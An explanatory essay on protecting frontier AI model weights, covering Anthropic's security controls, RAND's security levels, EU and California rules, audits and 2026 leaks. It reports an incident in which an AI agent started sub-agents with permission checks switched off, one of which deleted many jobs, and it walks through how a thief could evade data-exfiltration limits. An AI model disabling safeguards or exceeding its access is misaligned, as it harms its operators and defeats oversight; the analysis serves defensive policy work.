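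But Anthropic's explanation for leaving these attackers out had changed. In 2025, it argued that they didn't add much to the risks ASL-3 addressed. In February 2026, it wrote that stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This confirms that the company could not have met a stricter standard at that time, though it doesn't prove that the critics were right about its motive in May 2025.

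Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a security specialist, goes through the report's appendix on weight security. The appendix lists the same ten controls as in February, and the attackers in and out of scope are much the same. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop sophisticated insiders or states using new zero-day chains.

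| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights |
| Two-party approval | Requires a second employee to approve a request for access to the weights |
| Approved software only | Stops employees' computers from running anything not cleared in advance |
| Hardware security keys | Make staff log in with a physical token that won't work on a fake login page |
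| Approved devices only | Keep all but company-managed machines from logging in to systems with weights |
| Storage restrictions | Prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's control |
| Hourly logins | Make holders of powerful cloud accounts prove who they are every hour |
| Separated networks | Keep an attacker who breaks into one system from moving easily to others |
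| Central monitoring | Gathers activity records in one place and flags unusual patterns |
| Approved locations only | Reject sensitive operations from unknown networks, even with a valid login |

At least four of the ten security measures Anthropic lists make it harder to steal a login or use a stolen one. This emphasis is sensible because RAND's experts rated login theft among a crime syndicate's most promising methods. Two-party approval is the main obstacle to an employee acting alone. None of the ten covers staff vetting or building security, but Anthropic presents them only as notable examples from a larger programme.

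The list is hard to compare with RAND's scale because it gives almost no numbers. At SL3, RAND caps how many people may work with or copy the weights, but Anthropic doesn't publish its own figures. Anthropic also removed caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version of the August report, without identifying which six. There is a good reason to withhold the caveats, since an attacker would want to read them, but the public can tell only that most of the listed controls have some limitation, not how serious it is.

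Anthropic can't see inside its competitors' networks, so its statement about other developers is partly a guess. The guess is plausible because RAND reached a similar conclusion in 2024 and no lab has shown otherwise. The statement also suits Anthropic, because a weakness is less embarrassing when every lab shares it, though few companies volunteer that a foreign government could probably steal from them.

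The August report also gives three reasons why theft may become harder to prevent. Anthropic keeps adding computers at new suppliers, some of which have less mature security than others. AI is improving attackers' skills faster than defences are maturing. And as Anthropic checks its customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, people who want a powerful model without safeguards have fewer other ways to get one, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

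An incident that year showed that people can misuse a withheld model without taking its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic learned of the gap from an outside tip and closed it within a day.

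### How a data limit slows a thief

The limit on outgoing data is the control that most depends on what makes weights unusual, which is their size. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes up two bytes. The file is then 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes. The time needed to copy it out is the size divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 100 megabytes a second, it takes 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours.
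- At 1 megabyte a second, it takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

Without monitoring, the limit would only delay the theft. A thief with the faster connection can finish overnight, while one with the slower connection has to stay unnoticed for more than three weeks. If monitoring has a 10 per cent chance of catching the transfer on any given day, it catches the slow thief about 91 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²³) and the fast one about 2 per cent.

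A thief can cut the transfer from 23 days to about six by storing each weight in half a byte instead of two, which makes the model slightly worse. If the data centre has ten separate exits, each with its own limit of 1 megabyte a second, using all of them cuts the time further, to about 14 hours. The limit therefore has to apply to the total leaving the building, and whoever sets it has to assume that the thief will compress the file.

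The cap on outgoing data can't be as low as a security team might like, because the model has to answer customers. A service that sends out a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs 4 megabytes a second for its answers alone. A thief who disguised pieces of the weights as 1 per cent of that traffic would need about 19 months to get everything out, but foreign intelligence services have run longer operations.

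Some thefts avoid the limit. Anthropic has to send the weights to new data centres and presumably doesn't wait 23 days each time, so there must be a faster route for approved transfers. Anyone who can approve these transfers or change the limit can get around it. Someone who carries off a drive, or reads a machine's memory on the spot as in Habryka's example, doesn't use the network. The limit also doesn't protect algorithmic insights.

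Karnofsky considered these limits a fairly good bet, but worried that the effort to meet ASL-3 had focused too much on a few prominent measures. He thought Anthropic might have neglected many small, dull weaknesses that weren't specific to model weights.

### The security roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), which sets public goals for the company, reflects that worry. Its main security goal is "leveling up across the board". Anthropic has listed improvements in many areas and aims to complete a strong majority of them by 1 July 2027. In October 2026, it added the physical security of data centres and the security of the machines themselves to this goal, because it was starting to build its own data centres and run more of its hardware directly.

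The date looks late given Anthropic's own forecast. The company thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, which is one of the thresholds at which it recommends SL4 to the industry. If the forecast is right, such a model could exist months before Anthropic finishes its general repairs, and even then the company might not meet SL4.

Anthropic also aims to have, by 1 January 2027, complete central records of its critical development work and AI systems that search them for signs of theft or sabotage by people or other AI systems. This could reduce the danger from insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out. The August Risk Report gives an example of why Anthropic needs such records. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of very sensitive computers, and the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of those deleted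 a large number of other jobs. Staff noticed only because the jobs had disappeared, and they had no monitoring record to show what the agent had been trying to do.

Anthropic's most ambitious work is in its "moonshot" projects. One was to build a mock research environment with extreme security, including networks with no outside connection. Anthropic meant to finish the first phase by 15 May 2026. On 5 May it postponed this to 30 September so that staff could work on the general improvements first. It added that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

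On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the aims of the first phase. It had built a prototype of its main systems and workflows under extreme security, and had investigated which parts would take longest to change before they could run in isolation. Staff ran real workloads in the prototype to measure how much productivity they would lose, but Anthropic did not publish the result. It has begun to introduce some of the necessary controls in its ordinary systems.

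It also plans to soon deploy isolated systems for running finished models. This conflicts less with the doubts it expressed in May than it may seem to, because finished models are easier to isolate than research. RAND's 2026 data-centre design was also limited to finished models.

The other project checks that an answer came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built a prototype that works on its live service, and it now digitally signs all tokens that pass between its internal systems. So far the project has found one fault, which was extremely rare and harmless. The method is mainly meant to detect tampering, but it might also help against a thief who slowly smuggles out weights by hiding them in a model's answers, since the altered answers would not match what the model should have produced.

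Neither prototype has faced a serious attacker. The research environment also lacked matching physical security, which RAND considers essential at the highest security levels. Anthropic had left that for later and put most of its effort into measuring lost productivity.

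## Government rules on protecting model weights

No law set a minimum standard for security, so in May 2025 Anthropic was free to narrow its own standard eight days before having to meet it. The American government had relied on voluntary commitments, which seven companies made to the White House on 21 July 2023, including one on protecting model weights. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign US Government Commitment* (2023) names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The EU and California have since addressed weight security in law, in very different ways.

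### The commitments of July 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments for AI companies. In the third, companies agree to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property. They also agree to limit access to people whose jobs require it, keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", and run a programme to detect insider threats.

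The text does not specify which attackers these measures should stop. It sets only one standard for the insider programme, which must match the protection the company gives its most valuable trade secrets. A company that protected all its secrets poorly could therefore keep the promise while protecting its weights just as poorly.

The promise covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it left out GPT-4 and Claude 2. Nobody had the power to inspect a company or punish it for breaking the promise. Eight more companies joined in September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a bridge to government action. Apple joined in July 2024.

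Officials were already worried about espionage. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* cites earlier warnings from Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, and Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace, that China or another adversary might steal the leading companies' models to catch up.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the October 2023 order that had required developers to report how they protected their model weights. The companies had intended their voluntary commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text of the commitments doesn't specify whether a state or European law would count, so it is unclear whether the promise about weights still stands.

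### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect them adequately against theft. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool for meeting such obligations. Independent experts wrote the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Developers may also sign only part of the Code. The European Commission (2025) listed xAI as a signatory to the safety and security chapter alone.

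The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the official text. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The lead drafters assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to keep the rules focused on the frontier.

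A signatory to the Code must list in writing the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines the latter as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. RAND defines its OC3 attackers almost identically, but with the budget in dollars. The Code therefore sets a minimum close to RAND's SL3, though it doesn't use that term.

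The list must also include "other expected threat actors". Read literally, this requires a company that expects foreign spies to plan to stop them, though Anthropic thinks no lab can currently do so. I doubt the Commission would enforce that reading soon, because the Code also lets companies introduce protections in stages as their models improve. The Code defines insiders more broadly than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does, covering senior managers, researchers, spies who got themselves hired, and even an AI model that copies itself out of the company's systems.

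An appendix lists the measures. The company keeps a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypts stored copies, and checks at least every six months who and what has permission to use them. It runs background checks on people who might get access, and limits how fast data can leave through the software around the model. The list also includes confidential computing and periodic tests of employees' integrity, which belong to SL4, a higher level on RAND's scale, although the Code asks for confidential computing only "as appropriate".

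The Code sets no numerical limit on how many people may use or copy the weights, whereas RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 50 to work with them directly and 20 to copy them. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, if it explains why. Once anyone can download a model at least as good, the Code no longer requires a company to protect its model's weights. Sceptics of the danger from theft had made a similar argument.

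The company describes its defences in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain how far the defences follow relevant guidance, and the Code gives RAND's 2024 study as an example. The AI Office gets the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The public gets at most a summary. If someone steals the weights, the company must tell the AI Office within five days of learning of the theft.

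The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model or order its recall, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3 per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

### What SB 53 requires

California's governor signed *SB 53* on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

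A developer covered by the law must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's cybersecurity practices for keeping "internal or external parties" from altering or taking unreleased weights. The law doesn't specify how strong the protection must be or what kinds of attackers it must stop. A company could therefore satisfy this clause with practices meant to stop only amateurs, as long as it described them honestly and followed them.

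The law therefore turns a company's own promise into a legal duty. In 2025, Habryka's complaint that Anthropic was probably breaking its security policy led to an argument on a web forum. Now, if a company departs from its framework, California's Attorney General can sue. But the company can change the framework first, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's removal of sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3 would probably have been lawful under this rule.

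A vague framework is also legally safer than an ambitious one, because it contains fewer commitments to break. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic was earning that much about every eight minutes. A lawsuit would probably do more harm through bad publicity and the documents it brought to light than through the penalty.

California requires companies to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign agency copied a company's best model and used it for research, the company would not have to tell the state. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI would not have qualified either, since the hacker took no weights and nobody was hurt. The EU Code requires companies to report a theft even if it causes no death or injury.

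SB 53 does more for employees. It protects staff responsible for managing the risk of such incidents if they tell the authorities or their managers that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. For these staff, the law's definition of an incident also covers stolen weights that cause loss of property. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. The law would not have covered Aschenbrenner's decision to show a document to outside researchers, but it gives a security engineer a way to report evidence of a broken promise.

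| | White House commitments | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 16 volunteers | Signatories with the most advanced models | Large developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations |
| Class of attacker | None | About ten professionals with up to €1 million, plus insiders | None |
| Nearest RAND level | None | SL3 | None |
| Who gets the full details | Nobody outside the company | The AI Office | Nobody as a matter of routine |
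| Maximum penalty | None | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

Neither the Code nor SB 53 has separate rules for algorithmic insights, although the Code's general defences against intruders would help to protect them.

### RAND's four ways to govern lab security

The EU and California had each chosen an approach before there was much evidence about which would work for AI. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND looked for evidence in other industries. Funded partly by Open Philanthropy, they studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed people from government, AI companies and the security industry, then set out four options for the United States.

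Congress could create a regulator to enforce security standards. RAND imagines a new institute within the Commerce Department that would inspect labs in person, have government hackers attack them, and suspend the operations of a company that persistently failed to meet the standards. Every developer of high-risk models would have to comply, and the standards could require protection against attacks by states. This option would cost companies the most of the four.

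Alternatively, the government could make good security a condition of selling to federal agencies. It already has a programme that approves cloud services for government use, which it could extend to AI developers without a new law. Outside assessors would check each company, and companies handling more sensitive work would face stricter rules. However, labs can avoid the rules by declining government business, and some will if the rules are too demanding.

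Under the industry option, a consortium would write the standards, certify the companies that met them, and publish a list of those companies. Its members know what is practical in a working lab, and might be more willing to follow rules they had written themselves. But a consortium that needs members has a reason to keep its standards low. The main penalty for falling short would be the embarrassment of losing a certificate. That could matter if large customers insisted on one, though they care more about protecting their own records than about protecting model weights.

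The last option leaves security to the companies and offers them government help, such as intelligence about attackers, testing by government hackers and access to official vetting of staff. It requires nothing of them, so it does nothing about a company that is content with weak security.

| Option | Protection | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced federal standards | High | High | High |
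| Approval for government use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one option for everybody, because the choice depends on how much harm one expects from AI and how much one trusts the market. Someone who accepts that a lab bears only part of the loss from a theft has good reason to prefer enforced standards, since the other three options depend on companies seeing a benefit to themselves.

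Labs under enforced standards would still need the help offered under the last option. If an inspector finds that a lab would not stop a foreign intelligence service, the lab can't buy its own counterintelligence service. On this scale, the EU has something close to enforced standards, at about SL3 and without the government hackers in RAND's version. California has a form of self-regulation in which the state can punish labs that break their promises.

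### The federal position in December 2026

No major bill to regulate frontier AI had become federal law by early December 2026. California's SB 53 was one possible model for Congress, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no good way to keep up with the technology, because a state agency makes yearly recommendations and the legislature then has to pass a new law. The group preferred a bill passed by New York's legislature that required reasonable cybersecurity protections rather than just a description of them. It also wanted federal agencies to have the power to write and enforce standards.

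Compute thresholds like the one in SB 53 need updating because a fixed threshold can miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given performance keeps halving about every eight months, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched sixteen months later with 5 × 10²⁵, half of California's threshold. The EU's drafters had the opposite concern, that a fixed threshold would catch too many models.

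The federal government works with the labs on a voluntary basis. In his June 2026 testimony, Meserole said that many developers have their own channels to the government, including one to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also cited news of a deal that spring for the government to conduct national security reviews of companies' models before release. Because such a review examines what a model can do, a lab could pass it even if hundreds of employees were able to copy the weights.

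There is less public evidence of help from the intelligence agencies. In 2023 GovAI cited the White House adviser Anne Neuberger as saying that the government had already briefed leading labs on cybersecurity. Two years later RAND was still proposing wider access to the government's hackers and vetting programmes. The agencies may do much more in secret. Labs may also hold back because they cannot be sure that an agency will keep the weaknesses they admit private. Meserole asked for clearer rules on when such information could become public, and SB 53 deals with the same problem by exempting incident reports from California's public records law.

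### Checking a lab without exposing its defences

To judge whether a lab would stop a crime syndicate, an inspector needs its network plans, its access lists and the results of past test attacks, all of which a thief would also want. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect their security, if they describe what they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is sensible, but it means the public has to trust the company about the most important details.

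*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors read the secret material and publish their conclusions, much as accountants do with a company's books. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how far an outsider can rely on an audit. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors examine one system for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look at the whole company. At AAL-4, they could rule out serious deception.

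Unlike RAND's levels, these rate the audit rather than the lab's security, so a lab with poor security could have a very thorough audit. Suppose a lab claims that no more than 20 people can copy its weights, the limit at SL3. An auditor who relied on the lab might read a list of 20 names it supplied. One with deeper access would take the permissions directly from the computers, interview staff, and try the logins of people who weren't on the list. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to establish that no second copy existed on machines the lab hadn't mentioned.

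That extra work makes a clean report stronger evidence that a lab is secure. If half of all labs have a serious weakness and an audit finds it 60 per cent of the time, a lab that passes still has a 29 per cent chance of having one (0.2 ÷ 0.7). If the audit finds it 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 9 per cent.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. They consider the two highest levels not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Some of the co-authors work for organizations that might sell audits or related services, such as the testing company UL Solutions, so part of the enthusiasm for audits may be commercially motivated.

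An auditor who visited every lab would also know how to break into all of them. Open Philanthropy had a smaller version of this worry in 2019, when it wanted one expert to learn the weaknesses of several organizations. The proposal would let only part of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on the lab's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could summarize the material for the auditors. I find the second idea less convincing, because the auditors would then have to check that nobody had influenced what the summary left out.

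Even a short public conclusion can help an attacker. A criminal who reads that too many engineers can copy the weights learns whom to bribe. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a redacted version to outsiders. Publishing a fault only after the lab has fixed it would reduce the danger further, but the lab might then be slow to fix it.

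The auditors need protection from the company's influence too. The proposal includes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and labs, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed. Anthropic keeps adding computers at new suppliers, so findings about it could lapse within weeks.

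### Does a fixed standard invite box-ticking?

A lab that has to satisfy an inspector may neglect security measures that the rules don't require. Attackers change their methods faster than governments change rules, so the rules may also keep security staff working on outdated threats. Brundage and colleagues themselves list the risk of audits becoming a checkbox exercise among the most urgent challenges.

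One answer is to regulate the result, as the Code does by requiring companies to plan for an attack by ten professionals with €1 million and letting them replace a listed measure with a better one. An official can confirm in an afternoon that a lab encrypts its weights, but testing whether ten professionals would fail to steal them takes a team of that size several months. RAND's federal option combines a list of measures with government hackers who try to break in. This seems the best approach, since checking the list catches plain neglect with little effort and the attacks reveal what the list missed. It works less well against the most capable states, because testers can only partly imitate their methods.

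### Do the rules favour large firms?

Much of the cost of security does not depend on a company's revenue. Protection that costs $20 million a year would take 4 per cent of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 0.03 per cent at one earning $67 billion. Strict rules could therefore protect the leading labs from competition. Mitch and colleagues list barriers to small firms among the risks of government intervention.

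Lawmakers have mostly given smaller companies exemptions. California's SB 53 requires only companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework, and only those companies can be fined under it. The EU Code lets small companies report in less detail. But the harm from a stolen model depends on what the model can do, and a young lab with billions from investors could train a dangerous one while earning almost nothing. California's legislature recognized this gap and stated in the law that smaller developers' models might one day need further legislation.

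A better reply would be to base the duty on the model and subsidize the cost of meeting it. The Code already partly bases the duty on the model, by exempting models less capable than one anyone can download. RAND suggests that the government offer developers vetting and test attacks, which would help small labs most because they could never afford their own.

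## The security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level on RAND's scale meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. SL4 is the level needed to stop even a leading state's ordinary operations. The report came close to showing the public how well particular labs protect their weights, which neither the EU nor California does.

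### Who rated the labs

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter as its source for the ratings. Reuters could not independently verify the story. Anthropic disputed how the story described the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

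The company that objects to the reviews is also the only named source for who made them. In its statement, the company does not say whether RAND rated OpenAI too, or whether OpenAI showed the reviewers more. Faisal gives no date for the reviews either. Anthropic spent much of spring 2026 repairing its defences, so a rating from March could be out of date by December.

Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House's National Security Council who has studied both companies' security practices, gave a similar judgement on the record. She told the newspaper that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what it would take to stop a state as capable as China. She may have been drawing on the same reviews, in which case her view is weaker evidence than an independent one would be.

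In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta reports that Rosen thinks better security would require the labs to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the government to give labs specialist help and classified assessments of the threats they face.

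Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser whom RAND thanked in its 2024 report, saw a mismatch between what the labs say about the risks of AI and what they spend on security. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Her criticism doesn't depend on whether the labs are above or below SL3. Such a mismatch is to be expected of companies that bear only part of the loss from a theft.

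### What Anthropic's objection is worth

A reviewer without internal access can read a lab's policies, talk to former employees and examine any internet-facing systems, but cannot see the lab's access lists, network plans or test results. Such a review would provide less assurance than even AAL-1, the lowest level in the auditing scheme of Brundage and colleagues, which assumes that auditors can examine at least one system.

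Such a review can underestimate a lab's security by missing a defence that the lab keeps secret, or overestimate it by missing a forgotten copy of the weights on an unprotected server. From outside, it is easier to establish that a lab is below SL3 than that it is at SL3. RAND's benchmarks are cumulative, so one missing measure shows that a lab falls short, whereas a reviewer has to check every measure to confirm that the lab meets them.

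Suppose the list had 50 measures and an outsider could check only 30, all of which were in place. If each of the other 20 had an independent 5 per cent chance of being absent, the chance that the lab had them all would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The lab would therefore probably be missing at least one measure, despite passing every check an outsider could make. Anthropic's objection is thus a stronger reason to doubt that it has reached SL3 than to think it has done better.

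The objection also matters less because Anthropic had already published much of what a reviewer would need. Its standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, so anyone who compared it with RAND's scale could see that Anthropic was not promising full SL3. Its defences might have been stronger than it promised, but Anthropic admitted in its August Risk Report that it could not yet stop such insiders or states using new zero-days.

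Anthropic and its critics therefore agree that a capable state could probably steal the company's model weights. They disagree about how the reviews were done and perhaps about half a level on the scale. That half level makes little difference to a foreign intelligence agency, but it could matter to EU regulators, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's Code of Practice, which asks them to plan for attackers almost identical to those SL3 should stop.

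EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) usefully distinguishes the rating, which concerns the labs, from the warning about catastrophic misuse, which concerns their AI systems. The rating alone doesn't show how likely an attempted theft is, whether one has already succeeded, or how much damage a theft would do, which depends on the model.

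### What one number hides

A lab's defences can be much stronger in one area than in another, and a thief will look for the weakest. The table shows two imaginary labs that would get the same rating for the security of their weights if the reviewer based it on the weakest defence.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Software and networks | SL4 | SL2 |
| Staff vetting and insider monitoring | SL2 | SL4 |
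| Overall rating for weights | SL2 | SL2 |
| Research secrets, on RAND's separate scale | ISL1 | ISL3 |

A spy agency would try to bribe someone at Lab A and hack into Lab B. The two labs would therefore need quite different help, and Lab A could spend another $100 million on its networks without changing its rating. The overall rating also leaves out the last row, because RAND's scale for weights doesn't measure how well a lab protects its algorithmic insights.

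Much of the labs' visible effort in 2026 went into staff and buildings. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), citing an earlier Financial Times article, reports that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Meta's superintelligence lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

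Walls and turnstiles mostly guard against eavesdroppers and curious colleagues, so they protect ideas more than they protect model weights on a distant server. Recruiting from intelligence agencies helps protect both. Anthropic hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. It also has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA.

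In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure employees after they joined. An outside reviewer would find it especially hard to judge how well Anthropic keeps out trained agents, because successful spies don't appear in any public record.

### Leaks and break-ins during 2026

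Several failures that year gave outsiders a more direct view of the labs' security, although none involved the theft of model weights. In late March, Anthropic left unpublished material about Mythos Preview, including a draft announcement, publicly accessible online. Days later it accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. The company blamed human error both times.

Claude Code's source is the software around the model, including the instructions and tools that turn a language model into a programming assistant. Its leak exposed a small amount of know-how, because a competitor could learn from how Anthropic had put them together. The competitor would still have had to pay Anthropic for access to Claude or use another model.

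The April failure was more serious because outsiders used a model that Anthropic was withholding from general release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it only to selected partners. Two weeks later, press reports described a small group from a private online forum that had been using it since the day of the announcement. One member had access through work for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had guessed where to find the model online. The Next Web later gave a different account, in which a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that worked on Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

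These accounts probably describe one incident. Both involve contractors, and the key worked for two weeks, which matches the time between the announcement and the first press reports. Anthropic also learned of the problem from an outside tip, which could have been a journalist's enquiry. The differences are easy to reconcile, since the group would have needed both an address for the model and a key to use it. There may have been a second incident, but counting two on this evidence would probably overstate how often Anthropic lost control of the model.

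In September, outside researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break into the systems behind ChatGPT, according to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. They had OpenAI's permission, as part of a bug-hunting programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting such attacks, but criminals can use the same methods without reporting what they find.

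| Month in 2026 | What outsiders obtained | Could the company take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| March | Unpublished material about Mythos Preview | No |
| March | Claude Code's source | No, once people had copied it |
| April | Use of Mythos Preview | Yes, by cutting off access |
| September (reported) | Entry to systems behind ChatGPT | Yes, by repairing the flaws |

The April incident was embarrassing, but it was a much smaller failure than the kind of theft RAND's scale addresses, because Anthropic could end it by closing the gap.

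The incidents are weak evidence for the December ratings, because a company may be careless with a draft announcement and still guard its weights well. But none of Anthropic's three failures required an attacker with anything close to the million dollars that RAND assumes a crime syndicate can spend. They fit Karnofsky's worry about neglected, dull weaknesses. The April case also shows that a lab can lose control of a model through a supplier's staff, whom it does not hire or directly supervise.

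### Why the labs needed more protection than before

OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly had better security in December 2026 than in 2023, but their models had also become more attractive to thieves, and the thieves had become more capable.

Foreign intelligence services had noticed the models. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, wrote that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in what hackers could do. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen's article is also not evidence that the ministry planned to steal them.

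There is some evidence that stealing American models would have gained China less than this suggests. In June, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released a model that security researchers said could match the latest American ones at finding software flaws, though it lagged behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's in other tasks, according to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*. A stolen American model may therefore have offered China little advantage in finding flaws by the summer of 2026. Stealing a model that could help build its successors would offer a much larger advantage, a possibility Anthropic's chief executive has warned about.

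The labs were also running their models in more places. A 2025 study, covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, found that the leading AI data centres were vulnerable both to theft of their models and to cheap sabotage that could disable them for months. Sites still under construction, including those of OpenAI's Stargate project, probably had the same weaknesses, according to the study. Edouard Harris, a co-author, warned that it might be impossible to bring dozens of sites up to the required level of security after they were built.

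Each additional data centre that holds a model's weights gives thieves another place to steal them. If every data centre had an independent 2 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, a lab with five would face a 10 per cent chance of at least one theft, and a lab with 40 would face a 55 per cent chance. The lab with 40 would have to cut the risk at each site to about a quarter of a per cent to bring its overall risk down to 10 per cent. In practice, sites share software and suppliers, so their risks are not independent, but a shared weakness could let a thief into all of them.

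Attackers also gained from AI. Sabin (2026) reported in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others signed an open letter in August 2026 urging governments and technology companies to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. All four named companies sell AI or security products that could help with such preparation, so the letter was partly in their commercial interest.

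Stronger evidence appeared on the same day as the ratings. US officials told the New York Times that they suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI-powered tool called Artex to break into several government agencies, including sensitive networks at the CIA and the FBI. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), Artex can automate attacks and help hackers target many organizations. If the suspicion is right, the attackers broke into agencies that have had professional counterintelligence staff for decades, which no AI lab has.

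Automation makes it less reassuring that, as Bruce Schneier pointed out in 2019, even a spy agency has a limited budget and must choose its targets. Suppose an agency has 100 specialists and needs ten of them for a year to break into one organization, so it can attack ten a year. If software does four-fifths of the work, each attack needs only two specialists, and the agency can attack 50.

OpenAI and Anthropic were probably among the first ten already. The change would be worse for organizations further down the list, such as data-labelling firms, chip suppliers and smaller cloud companies. They have less money for security, and a thief might reach a lab through them. The same tools help the labs find and repair their own flaws, but a lab cannot repair its suppliers' systems.

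### Secrets about encryption

Some of the most dangerous information the labs held in December 2026 consisted of discoveries rather than models. On 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and six other companies urged organizations to switch as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

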